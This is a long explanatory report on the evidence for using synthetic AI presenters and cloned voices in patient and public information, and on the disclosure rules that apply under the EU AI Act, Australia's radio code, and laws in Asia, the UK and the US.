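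Law societies, accountancy institutes and other professional bodies can judge their plans by asking whether the audience could spot a mistake. Solicitors watching a training video on new court rules can look the rules up, but most tenants watching a guide to contesting an eviction can't, and they may lose their home if the deadline it gives is wrong. A public guide like this needs to name a lawyer who has approved the script. It also needs a date, because the video will still give the old rules after the law changes.

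### What the experiments found

A realistic synthetic presenter seems to convey instructions about as well as a person does, but the effect of disclosing that the presenter is synthetic is less certain. Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 650 American adults to imagine having dental implant surgery. Each then watched one of five videos with the same aftercare instructions. The speaker was a real woman, a lifelike avatar or a cartoonish avatar, and the researchers told some viewers of each avatar that AI had generated the video.

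| Video | Likely to follow the instructions (1 to 7) | Likely to return to the dentist (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.52 | 6.48 | 4.69 |
| Lifelike avatar, undisclosed | 6.53 | 6.32 | 4.59 |
| Lifelike avatar, disclosed | 6.36 | 6.16* | 4.61 |
| Cartoonish avatar, undisclosed | 6.27* | 5.97* | 4.56 |
| Cartoonish avatar, disclosed | 6.42 | 6.16* | 4.52 |

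*\* Significantly lower than for the real person.*

People understood the instructions equally well in every version. Benadof and colleagues conclude that disclosure made people less willing to return to the dentist but didn't change their intention to follow the instructions. However, they compared each avatar only with the real person. Willingness to return was about 0.16 points lower for the disclosed lifelike avatar than for the undisclosed one, and 0.19 points higher for the disclosed cartoonish avatar than for its undisclosed version. Both differences could easily be chance. The study is better evidence that patients prefer a dentist who uses a real person than that disclosure makes them less willing to return.

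The choice between a human and a synthetic voice may matter little if the two are closely matched. In *Voice and Choice*, Maxim, Cooks and colleagues (2025) recruited 313 Black American adults aged 45 to 75 who were overdue for bowel cancer screening. An animated health assistant spent about six and a half minutes explaining the risks and a home test kit. Some participants heard a human recording, and others heard a synthetic voice that the researchers had picked from 37 candidates because it was closest to the recording in pitch and pace. Intentions to get screened were equivalent in the two groups, meaning that any difference was reliably smaller than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. A second experiment, with 106 people and a different assistant, also found the two voices equivalent.

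Both studies measured what people said they would do, and nobody in the dental study had had surgery. In *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested real patients, randomly assigning 180 people in a hospital in Lanzhou, China, to one of three groups. One group received the usual talk and written materials, another heard a recording in a clone of their doctor's voice, and the third heard one in a clone of their own voice. The researchers told everyone beforehand that the recordings were AI-generated.

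Immediately afterwards, patients could recite 73% of the key points after the usual talk, 87% after a recording in the doctor's cloned voice and 93% after one in their own cloned voice. It is hard to tell why the recordings did better than the talk, because staff had also tailored them to each patient's education, occupation and concerns. The two kinds of recording had the same content, though, so the difference between them probably comes from the voice. A month after leaving hospital, the patients who had heard their own voice also reported sticking to their treatment better than the others.

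### Languages, literacy and emergencies

For some patients, the alternative to a synthetic voice is having a relative interpret. In *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*, a group in the UK discussed Dora, an automated call that checks on people after eye surgery. One said that when a machine rang and spoke English, "I just put the phone down." The group thought a call in Turkish would let them speak about their health without family or interpreters present, but they were wary of fraud and wanted strong measures to verify that a call was genuine.

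Software can produce a video in a dozen languages in an afternoon, but someone qualified has to check each version. A hospital should therefore offer only as many languages as it can check.

Spoken instructions ought to help people who struggle with reading, and one of the Mayo patients praised the avatar because it "takes reading comprehension out of the process". But more than 90% of those patients had been to college, and the hospital tested its next version on its own staff, so the tests probably included few people who struggle with reading. In *AI-Generated Avatar Videos for Postoperative Patient Education Among Health Care Workers*, Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2026) gave 38 volunteers either avatar videos or a written handout. The video group scored 8.9 out of 10 on a quiz and the handout group scored 8.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The volunteers rated the videos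 as clearer, but the videos took them 15 minutes and the handout took 9.

The dental study found that the cartoonish avatar did more harm among people with less education. A cheap or playful design may fail with the patients it is supposed to reach, so a hospital should test its video with them before using it widely.

The gain in speed is easier to demonstrate. Nine of the Mayo videos took two to three hours in total to make, including preparing and reviewing the scripts. In an outbreak or a flood, an agency could use the same method to change an instruction without booking a studio or waiting for a presenter, though a clinician or an emergency official would still need to approve the words. Fixed scripts suit emergencies better than a conversational presenter does, because the facts change quickly and nobody has time to check thousands of separate replies.

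### Borrowed authority

Patients reasonably assume that a doctor in a white coat has a medical degree and a registration, and that there is somebody to complain to. A designer can put the same coat on an avatar in seconds, making it look qualified when it has none of these. Adding "AI-generated" does not fully correct the impression, since viewers may still think a doctor wrote or approved the advice.

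Clothes affect how people judge an avatar. In *Avatar Appearance Beyond Pixels* (2025), people rated a professionally dressed man as more competent than a casually dressed one, but rated a woman in professional clothes as less warm. *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) asked people about the features of a medical avatar. Showing the answer as text on the screen contributed most to their trust. The hospital uniform contributed least, though its effect was still positive. A hospital can thus get most of the benefit from captions, which, unlike a uniform, do not imply a qualification.

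Making a synthetic voice sound authoritative can also distort how people judge health information. Maxim and colleagues played a third group a version of the synthetic voice that was about 10% faster and 20% lower, with a falling pitch, to suggest confidence and expertise. These listeners rated the information as slightly more accurate than those who heard the unaltered synthetic voice did (4.19 against 4.05 out of 5), although the script was the same. They were no more likely to intend to get screened.

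People still respond to a lifelike presenter when the video is labelled as AI-generated. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, showed 536 people in China a video about sleep with either a more or a less humanlike presenter. Both versions carried an "AI-generated" label and a medical disclaimer. The more humanlike presenter gave viewers a stronger sense of being with someone, but it had no direct effect on their trust in the information. Viewers who felt that presence more strongly also tended to find the presenter more credible and trust the advice more. Because the study measured all three responses at the same time, it cannot establish which led to which.

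A synthetic presenter's authority can be legitimate, however. The Mayo surgeon's patients had good reason to trust his replica because he was a real person who had treated them and worked with the team that approved every answer. They would no longer have good reason to trust it if the software began composing replies he had never seen, even though the label "AI-generated" would still be true.

The Lanzhou trial suggests that hospitals can often do without a doctor's voice. Patients remembered more when they heard the advice in their own voice, which carries no medical authority. Avoiding presenters dressed as doctors also helps protect patients. In January 2026, Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust in London warned of videos in which invented doctors endorsed weight-loss patches, as Pye (2026) reported in *Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss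 products*.

### If a label puts people off sound advice

Suppose a screening message reaches 100,000 people and 40% of them book a test. If a label reduced this to 39%, a thousand fewer people would be tested, and some of them might have a cancer that nobody finds in time. A doctor could fairly ask why patients should bear that risk just to be told that the voice is synthetic, when the advice is correct either way.

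There is little evidence that a label has this effect on health advice, but the studies are too small to rule it out. In the dental experiment, intention to follow the instructions was 0.16 points lower with the disclosed lifelike avatar than with the real person. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a very slight gain to a loss of about a third of a point. *From AI labels to trust*, a general experiment on AI videos, found that a label made them seem less authentic but did not directly lower trust or people's intention to use the information. Even a small effect would matter in a national campaign, so an assurance that people don't mind is not an adequate answer to the objection.

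One reason to disclose a synthetic voice is that patients are entitled to take the source of advice into account. A doctor may not deceive a patient into accepting a treatment, even one that would work, and a hospital should not avoid this rule by letting patients believe that a synthetic voice is a nurse. Some people will decide badly once they know, but doctors already accept that risk whenever they ask for consent.

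The calculation also leaves out the loss of trust that could follow if patients discover the concealment. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, patients generally had difficulty telling that videos with avatars of eye doctors were AI-generated, so a hospital could probably hide this from most patients, but not from everyone, as the Lyon student showed. A patient who discovers that a nurse was software may doubt the hospital's other advice, including advice that came from people. The dental and Lyon studies did not measure this loss of trust, which could be larger or smaller than the loss from a label but would affect every later message instead of only the labelled one.

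Leaving off the label would also make bad advice more persuasive, and a hospital can't leave it off only when the advice is right. People who knew that S.A.R.A.H. was software had a reason to check its answers about lecanemab.

If a pilot shows that patients follow a person more readily than a labelled avatar, the hospital can use a person. In Lyon, recording a human voice took only 12.5 minutes longer per video, which is worth the time if it leads even a few more people to get tested. Sometimes no person will be available, for example when a hospital has a translator to check an urgent message but nobody to read it on camera. Without a labelled synthetic voice, there would then probably be no message in that language. The hospital can also state in the notice, as Bradford does, that clinicians and translators have checked the words, which gives a hesitant patient a better reason to follow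 the advice than a presenter's white coat would.

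## Checking what European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires institutions that address people in the European Union to disclose most realistic synthetic presenters, even when the advice is sound and a label might put some people off. An institution still has to work out whether its item falls under the rule and, if so, what the audience must see or hear.

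Three documents help establish what European law requires, but only the AI Act is binding. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission reads Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives detailed labelling instructions for organisations that choose to sign it.

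Article 50 divides the duties between providers, which supply AI systems under their own names, and deployers, which use them under their own authority. Providers must design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated content. Deployers must label deep fakes and some AI-written text, and must tell people when software infers their emotions. An EU agency that launched something like S.A.R.A.H. today, with a lifelike face, live answers and analysis of users' expressions, would probably have most of these duties.

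### Is the institution a deployer?

An institution that puts out a synthetic presenter is nearly always a deployer. The European Commission looks at who takes responsibility for deciding to use an AI system and for how it is used. The institution doesn't need technical control of the software. A hospital that has a studio make its avatar video remains the deployer if the studio works under the hospital's responsibility and control. Journalists and designers who follow their employer's instructions are not separate deployers.

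A company that commissions an advertising agency but has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. This will rarely apply to a health agency, because a health agency that approves a synthetic doctor has had a say in how AI is used. Broadcasters that only transmit other people's material are not deployers either. The Commission encourages them to keep any label the material carries, and media law may require more.

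Deployers are harder to identify when a programme has several partners. Under the Commission's test, both Channel 4 and the production company behind its Dispatches film could have been deployers.

The rules also apply to institutions outside the EU if they foresee that people inside it will see or hear the synthetic content. The Commission treats posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as meeting this condition. On this reading, Article 50 covers a British hospital's public avatar video, although a European regulator is unlikely to spend much time on a video meant for British patients.

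Material used only for scientific research is outside the Act, so researchers running a study like the one in Lyon could probably still conceal a cloned voice until the end. Anyone using the same recordings in an ordinary course would have to disclose the cloned voice from the start.

### Is the item a deep fake?

Only images, audio and video can be deep fakes. The European Commission breaks the Act's definition into four criteria, and an item must meet all of them:

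1. It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist.
3. The subject is a person, object, place, entity or event. A person's voice counts, and so does a realistic avatar or persona.
4. The item would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful.

The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists three criteria instead of four because it does not treat the third as a separate step. The test is otherwise the same.

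The second criterion is surprising because the Act refers to "existing persons", which most readers would take to exclude people who have never lived. The Commission includes them because a plausible invented person can deceive an audience as well as a replica can. OFF Radio Kraków's Emilia and the Dispatches presenter would therefore both count. A broadcaster could argue in court that this stretches the wording of the Act, and might win, but planning a programme on that assumption would be unwise.

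Accurate content can also meet the fourth criterion. Authenticity concerns where an item came from and how it was made, including whether real people took part, while truthfulness concerns the facts. Since the Act says "authentic or truthful", an accurate news bulletin can be a deep fake if listeners would wrongly believe a person had read it. Two of the Commission's examples don't depend on anyone saying something false. In one, audio clones of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters discuss the news with a guest. In the other, a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results.

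The deployer's intentions don't matter either. ARN could not have avoided the definition by showing that it intended Thy as an experiment and meant no harm.

A deployer has to consider everyone who could foreseeably encounter the item, including children, older people and people with little digital or general knowledge. If the item would mislead these groups, that may be enough to make it a deep fake. A station that has announced its artificial hosts in the press therefore can't rely on regular listeners knowing about them. For a national health agency, the foreseeable audience is nearly everyone. The deployer doesn't have to consider every possible repost, however, and can judge a video in a staff newsletter by its effect on staff.

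Some uses of AI fall outside the definition because they do not change what the audience believes about the person. The Commission's examples include a real science presenter standing in front of an AI-made animation of retreating glaciers, and a radio recording with the noise removed. A station cannot call it a technical adjustment if the software generates a sentence in a reporter's voice that she never recorded.

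### Does an exception apply?

One exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. It will rarely matter to a newsroom or a hospital.

A lighter rule applies to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. The deployer must still disclose the deep fake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission reads this narrowly and applies the ordinary rule to any item that is both informative and creative. OFF Radio Kraków could have called its interview with the dead poet Wisława Szymborska fiction, but it would have had trouble showing that a culture programme was not also meant to inform.

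Documentaries can sometimes qualify for the lighter rule. A film like the Dispatches edition probably would not, since it reported on what AI was doing to real professions. An EU broadcaster that repeated the idea would have to label the presenter from the start and so lose the surprise. Article 50 has no exception for temporary deception in the public interest. This is probably a small drawback, since few programmes need to deceive viewers this way.

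The exception for human review is the one most likely to mislead editors. Article 50 requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, except when someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. The review must cover the substance and include at least a fact-check. Correcting the grammar or glancing at the page is not enough. The responsible person or body must be easy to find, with contact details. The exception no longer applies if software substantially rewrites the text after approval.

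**This exception covers text but not audio or video.** The rule on deep fakes has no equivalent exception. A civil protection agency can use AI to draft a flood warning, have an official approve it and publish the text without a label. If a clone of the agency's director then reads out the same words, the agency must label the recording. An assurance like Bradford's that experts have checked the words would not replace the statement that the presenter is an AI-generated avatar.

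The difference makes some sense because, according to the introduction to the European Commission's Code, disclosure is meant to tell people about an item's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Checking a script makes the words more reliable, but the director still did not speak them. A newsroom that assumes an editor's approval is enough may therefore break the law in its podcast even if its website complies.

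Neither rule seems to cover a human newsreader who reads out an unchecked AI script. The audience hears a real person, so there is no deep fake, and the Commission defines text as characters that people can read, which seems to exclude speech. Yet listeners might want to know about this more than about a synthetic voice reading a carefully edited article.

### What must the audience be told, and when?

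Article 50 requires clear and distinguishable disclosure no later than when a person first encounters the item. The European Commission takes this to mean that people must be able to notice the disclosure, understand it and tell it apart from its surroundings, without special software or extra clicks. A line in the terms of use does not meet this standard, and neither does a machine-readable mark in the file, which the audience cannot see or hear.

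The timing rule applies to each person separately. Someone who turns on the radio at noon first encounters the presenter at noon, even if the station played a disclosure at eleven. If people are likely to join partway through, the deployer should repeat the notice where possible.

Disclosing a synthetic presenter only in the end credits is too late. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act, the Guidelines and the Code, lists this among the practices that do not comply. The Guidelines do not mention end credits, so this is the firm's reading, but it follows from the timing rule because viewers have already watched the presenter by the time the credits appear. The Code mentions end credits only as a possible place for disclosure in creative works, and it still requires disclosure in those works by the viewer's first exposure.

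Deployers don't have to label deep fakes that they generated before 2 August 2026, though the Commission encourages them to. For text, the publication date counts instead, so an unreviewed AI article written in July and published in September needs a label. A hospital may leave its old avatar videos unlabelled, but if it generates new narration to update one of them, it should label the new version.

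### The Code of Practice

The Code turns these general requirements into instructions for design and placement. It uses "will" for measures that signatories must take, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Its main rules for deployers are as follows.

| Item | What signatories must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deep fake video | Show the letters "AI" in an icon or equivalent label, on the picture and clear of other graphics | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
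| Deep fake audio, no screen | Include a short spoken disclaimer in plain language | At the start; in long or live items, also after interruptions and at regular intervals where appropriate |
| Deep fake audio, screen available | Include the spoken disclaimer and show the label on the screen | As for other audio |
| Deep fake for staff only | Give a clear notice, which may be in the software or the room instead of the item | Before staff see or hear it |
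| Unreviewed AI text on a matter of public interest | Put the label at the top or near the headline | From the start |

For video, the European Commission's Code suggests putting the label in the top right corner and encourages signatories to keep it on screen throughout, which also helps if someone later cuts out a clip. A spoken notice can be added to the visible label but cannot replace it. The EU offers three free icons, chosen after user testing: one for fully generated material, one for modified material and a basic one that deployers can add their own words to. There is no official audio equivalent yet.

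Under these rules, a programme like Thy's would need a spoken disclosure at 11am and another after each advertising break, with a label on any phone or car display. The Code does not define "regular interval" in minutes or prescribe the wording of the disclosure. A station may use a short tone instead of a sentence, but only if it also explains to the public what the tone means.

The spoken disclaimer can be in the language of the item or in English, but the Code also requires signatories to consider how well their audience knows the language. English would be a poor choice for a recording aimed at Turkish-speaking patients. The Code calls for similar care in sensitive settings, such as medicine, and for accessible notices. Its examples include labels that screen readers can detect and a vibration that warns deaf users before deep fake audio plays.

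Signatories also need internal procedures to make sure labels appear. Media organisations can use their existing procedures if these meet the Code's requirements. The Code encourages all signatories to let outsiders report missing labels. If a report is well founded, the signatory must correct the breach without undue delay.

### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the section for deployers, according to the European Commission's signatory list (2026). The deployers include Lufthansa, Iberdrola and Getty Images, along with many marketing agencies and small consultancies. The list includes no public-service broadcaster or national health agency.

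Some news publishers have signed, including the Lithuanian sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and several Greek ones. The signatory closest to a national broadcaster is Alter Ego Media, a Greek group understood to own the private television channel Mega. Public bodies that signed include the European Court of Auditors, the National Bank of Romania and Barcelona's provincial council. The Commission publishes only signatories' names, so a broadcaster that signed under an unfamiliar company name would be easy to miss.

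A separate section of the Code covers providers. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the avatar company Synthesia have signed it. ElevenLabs, which supplied Thy's voice, is not on the list of signatories. Providers can comply with the Act without signing, but a newsroom should ask any supplier that hasn't signed how it marks its files. Systems that were already on the market in August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

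A health agency seems to have little to lose by signing the Code. The label rules put the Act's existing duties into practice, and regulators will mainly check whether signatories have followed the Code. Organisations that have not signed must show that their own approach is adequate, and the European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's. They can also expect more requests for information. However, neither signing nor using an official icon conclusively proves compliance.

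### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Article 99 of the Act lets each member state decide how far fines apply to its public authorities, so a health agency in one country may risk a fine for a video that would bring no fine in another, even though it would break the same law in both.

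National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules, handle most of the enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's institutions. The Commission's AI Office has a limited role and would not normally deal with a broadcaster or hospital that uses another company's software. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a market surveillance authority, so a complaint from a single listener could start a case.

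Neither the European Commission's questions and answers on Article 50 nor its page of signatories mentions a fine or formal decision. There may still have been some, since national authorities handle most cases. An institution choosing a label now can use the Commission's examples, but there is no known ruling on a presenter like its own.

### A worked example: the chief medical officer's voice

Suppose a national health agency in the EU wants to tell parents when measles vaccination sessions will take place. It makes a one-minute video of photographs and captions, narrated in a clone of its chief medical officer's voice. She has agreed, the agency's doctors have written the script, and the dates are correct. The agency plans to post the video online and send the soundtrack to radio stations.

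The agency is the deployer because it decided to use the clone and what to use it for, even if an outside studio operated the software. Radio stations that only play the recording are not deployers. The agency should still take reasonable steps to make sure their listeners hear the disclosure, for instance by making it a condition of using the recording.

The narration meets all four criteria for a deep fake. It closely resembles a real person's voice, and parents would assume that she had recorded it. Her consent, the correct dates and the agency's good intentions don't change that impression.

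No exception applies to the video. It informs the public, so it does not qualify for the lighter rule for creative works. The doctors' review does not exempt the narration either, because that exemption covers text and the narration is audio. If the agency publishes the same dates in an article and takes editorial responsibility for it, the doctors' review can exempt the article from the rule on AI-written text.

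The agency therefore has to show a label when the video starts. Since the video lasts only a minute, the simplest option is to leave the label on screen throughout. The radio version must open with a spoken disclosure. The agency could use the same soundtrack for the video so that parents who listen without watching also hear the disclosure.

The basic "AI" icon, with a few words explaining that the voice is synthetic, describes the video most accurately. Orrick says the "AI generated" icon is for items with no human-created elements and no human editorial control beyond prompting, which does not fit a script written by doctors. The "AI modified" icon is for existing human-made material that AI has partly changed. It does not quite fit either, because the chief medical officer never recorded this message.

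Besides labelling her voice, the agency needs a legal basis under data protection law to use it and must follow any national law on the use of a person's voice. A more prominent label can't replace her agreement if she withdraws it.

### Changing the presenter

If the agency replaces the chief medical officer with a realistic doctor who does not exist, it still needs the label. The European Commission explicitly includes realistic AI-generated avatars and personas. It remains unclear whether the Court of Justice would accept such a broad reading of "existing persons", but the agency gains nothing by leaving the label off material for parents until the court rules.

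The picture of a cartoon hedgehog is not a deep fake, because nobody is likely to mistake a talking hedgehog for a real one. The Commission's examples of content that is not a deep fake include a similar case, a video of mice arguing about cheese. If the hedgehog speaks with the chief medical officer's cloned voice, however, listeners may believe that she recorded the part, and the soundtrack could still be a deep fake. If the voice is synthetic but unfamiliar, the agency could cite another of the Commission's examples, which exempts voices for fictional characters when there is no deception about who the narrators are.

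A cartoon of a human doctor is a borderline case. The Commission says that photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deep fake, but that photorealism does not decide the matter. An agency would have to judge how real the cartoon seems to the least experienced members of its audience, and two careful agencies could disagree.

If parents can ask the presenter questions, the rule for interactive systems applies, and it binds the provider. An agency that builds its own assistant, or has one built, and launches it under its own name is a provider as well as a deployer. It must therefore make sure that parents learn at the start that they are dealing with AI. Calling the presenter an "assistant" is too vague. One notice is often enough in other settings, but the Commission thinks health advice will probably need periodic reminders. The presenter must also disclose that it is AI if someone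 asks.

The Act makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious, but an agency serving the general public can hardly rely on this exception, because the Commission wants there to be almost no doubt that AI is in use, even among vulnerable people who might use the service. The hedgehog would therefore need a notice once it started answering questions, although it might not need one in a video. If the agent has a realistic human face or voice, the deep fake rule applies too. The Code of Practice does not cover the rule for interactive systems, so signing it would not show that the agency had complied with that rule.

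The Mayo Clinic's approach, in which software matches each question to an answer that doctors have already approved, is harder to classify. Patients speak to what looks like a surgeon and get a reply, which is very close to the two-way exchange the rule is meant to cover. But the Commission excludes AI tools that only search for and retrieve information without generating or changing it, and a hospital could argue that choosing one of ten finished videos is retrieval. Even if that argument succeeded, it would make little practical difference, because the hospital would still have to label the replica as a deep fake.

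The Guidelines are least clear about the most common case, a generic synthetic voice that reads an article aloud. The Commission's examples of what is and is not a deep fake don't include it. The voice imitates nobody in particular, but it may sound like a person who could exist, and an older listener might well believe that someone had read the article. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, so this could be enough to make the voice a deep fake.

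A publisher could reply that audience expectations are part of the test, and that people who press a "listen" button expect software to do the reading. It could add that the recording faithfully reproduces an article by a named author. The Commission also says that changes that improve accessibility may be too minor to create a deep fake. But that passage concerns changes to existing content, and a new voice track is more than a change of format.

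The publisher's case is weaker if the voice breathes and hesitates like a radio presenter than if it sounds plainly mechanical. It is weaker still if the recording goes out as a podcast, where listeners do not see the button and are used to human hosts. Until a regulator or court settles the question, publishers would do well to label these recordings with a short spoken disclosure at the start and a visible "AI" label beside the player. A human editor's approval of the article does not remove the need for either.

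## Checking the rules in other countries and in professional codes

The EU requires the institution that uses a deep fake to label it. Many countries outside the EU put the main duty on the company that supplies the AI tool or on the platform that carries the result, so a newsroom or health agency there may comply with the law without telling its audience that a voice or presenter is synthetic. Australia puts the duty on the broadcaster in one industry, commercial radio, through a rule specifically for synthetic presenters.

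### Australia's radio code

Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026. Section 11 applies to any news programme or regular programme "hosted by a synthetic voice generated by artificial intelligence". A programme is regular if the station schedules it at least once a month. The station must provide "appropriate transparency" in at least one of three ways:

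- during the episode or a later one
- on a website or social media channel belonging to the programme or the station
- in any other way the station considers appropriate.

The stations' trade body, Commercial Radio & Audio, drafted the code, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), registered it in February 2026. According to ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, it is the first broadcasting code in the country to address AI. Samantha Yorke, ACMA's chief AI officer, explained in a radio interview that the code is not voluntary (ACMA, 2026). The industry writes the rules, and the regulator decides whether they are good enough and can then act against stations that break them. Yorke stressed that stations may still use synthetic hosts if they disclose them.

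The rule would have covered Thy, CADA's undisclosed host, but the station could have complied with one line on its website or a sentence in some later episode. A listener could have heard the programme every day for six months without coming across either. Article 50, by contrast, requires disclosure by the time each person first encounters the item.

The section also covers only the hosting of a programme, so it exempts weather, traffic, music, advertisements and any other item within the programme. A human host can introduce a synthetic reporter without disclosing that the reporter is synthetic. If a person hosts the programme, a bushfire warning in a synthetic voice would probably need no disclosure either. The code's separate section on emergency broadcasts requires procedures for getting warnings on air quickly and accurately but does not mention synthetic voices.

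Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* that streaming is also exempt. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, asked stations to apply the code's safeguards to their on-demand services voluntarily and said new regulations might follow if they did not. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, told Dudley-Nicholson that the disclosure rule was "not close to good enough". He wanted legislation requiring that people be told whenever they were not listening to a human.

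Enforcement depends on complaints, and listeners are unlikely to complain about a host they don't know is synthetic. A listener must have heard the broadcast on air and must complain to the station in writing within 30 days. The station then has 30 business days to reply, or 45 if it needs to investigate, before she can take a dispute to ACMA. The code also excuses trivial breaches, reasonable mistakes and reasonable reliance on information from someone else. A station that buys a programme and accepts the supplier's word that the host is human may therefore not be in breach.

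Other Australian institutions are outside the code. The two national broadcasters, the ABC and SBS, write their own codes, which do not need the regulator's approval, according to ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice*. Commercial television still works under a code from 2015. In 2025, ACMA refused to register the industry's proposed replacement because it did not think the safeguards were adequate. A hospital or law society that puts a synthetic presenter on its own website has no duty under any of these codes.

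### China, South Korea and India

China has the broadest of the three Asian regimes. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, set duties for three groups. Companies that offer AI generation services must add labels that people can notice and hidden data that software can read. Platforms must look for the hidden data and tell viewers when content is, or may be, synthetic. Anyone who posts synthetic content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. For audio, the label is a spoken notice or a sound signal at the start, the end or a suitable point in between. The accompanying national standard defines the signal as the rhythm of the letters "AI" in Morse code, which few listeners will understand without an explanation.

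The Measures have no general exemption for news organisations or public bodies, so an agency that posts a synthetic newsreader online has to declare it. They let a service supply a file without a noticeable label if the user asks for one, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A newsroom that asks for files without the label so it can add its own graphics therefore becomes responsible for labelling them.

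South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. They must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, and must label its output. If the output is sound, images or video that people would find hard to distinguish from reality, the business must disclose that it is AI-generated in a way users can readily recognise. Artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice. Fines can reach 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), though the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

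The responsible ministry distinguishes these businesses from people who merely use an AI tool. A Korean broadcaster that makes a bulletin with another company's avatar software would probably count as a user and so have no duty under the Act to label it. If the broadcaster put an interactive newsreader in its own app, it would be offering an AI service and would have that duty.

India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means artificially created or altered audio or visuals that depict a person or event in a way people are likely to take as real. Online services that let people create or share such material must label it prominently and embed data identifying its origin. Synthetic audio must begin with a spoken disclosure. The largest social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check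 the answer by technical means and label synthetic uploads.

Indian newsrooms and health agencies therefore mostly encounter the rule as a question on an upload form. The definition excludes text, routine editing, noise reduction and good-faith work to improve accessibility or translate material, provided the original is not materially changed. A hospital might argue that this exception covers a doctor's cloned voice reading a Tamil translation, but the argument is risky because the clone produces a recording of words the doctor never spoke.

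### The United Kingdom

No British law requires broadcasters to label synthetic voices. Ofcom, the regulator, relies on general rules in its Broadcasting Code, and in April 2023 it reminded broadcasters that these apply to synthetic media. News must be duly accurate and impartial, and factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience. The rule against misleading the audience is aimed at content that causes harm or offence. A synthetic voice that reads a correct script may mislead listeners about who is speaking without causing either.

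This approach could allow Channel 4's Dispatches film because the British test depends on the whole programme and its effect. It also leaves editors uncertain, because they have to judge whether a concealed synthetic voice would materially mislead the audience without a list of examples like the European Commission's. British hospitals and professional bodies are not broadcasters, so they don't have even the Broadcasting Code to consult for material on their own websites.

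### The United States

American institutions face varying state laws and one important federal rule, which covers telephone calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The ruling came weeks after New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice. Callers who use an artificial voice generally need the recipient's prior consent, and must state at the start of the call which business or person is responsible for it. They do not have to disclose that the voice is synthetic, though the FCC proposed requiring this in August 2024.

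These rules are looser for some health calls. Calls for emergency purposes need no consent, and a patient who gives a hospital her number has generally agreed to calls about her care. The FCC has also said that the Act does not restrict official calls by federal and state governments, but does restrict calls by local governments. On that reading, a state health department could call every household with a vaccination reminder in a synthetic voice, but a county health department would need consent. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act, so a county should take legal advice before relying on any of this.

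**California**'s AI Transparency Act regulates companies that make generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, if the systems are publicly accessible in the state. These companies must embed hidden data about a file's origin in images, video and audio, which Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) calls a "latent" disclosure. They must also give users the option of adding a "manifest" disclosure, which people can see or hear. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains that providers must supply a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. The legislature moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from January 2027.

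The Act does not require a newsroom that uses one of these systems to tell its audience anything. The newsroom still benefits, because its supplier should be delivering files that software can recognise as synthetic. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from Senator Josh Becker's office, quotes the three academics who chaired the EU's working group on marking and detection as saying that the European rules "are aligned with" California's. An institution that publishes in both the EU and California can therefore ask a supplier for one set of marks.

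Since January 2025, California's health laws have required hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to communicate clinical information to patients to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human being. The disclaimer must come at both the start and the end of audio messages and stay on screen throughout videos. The duty does not apply if a licensed health worker has read and reviewed the communication, so a doctor-approved message in a cloned voice could therefore go out without a label in California but not in Sweden. The Californian rule also does not cover general announcements to the public, such as when a clinic will open.

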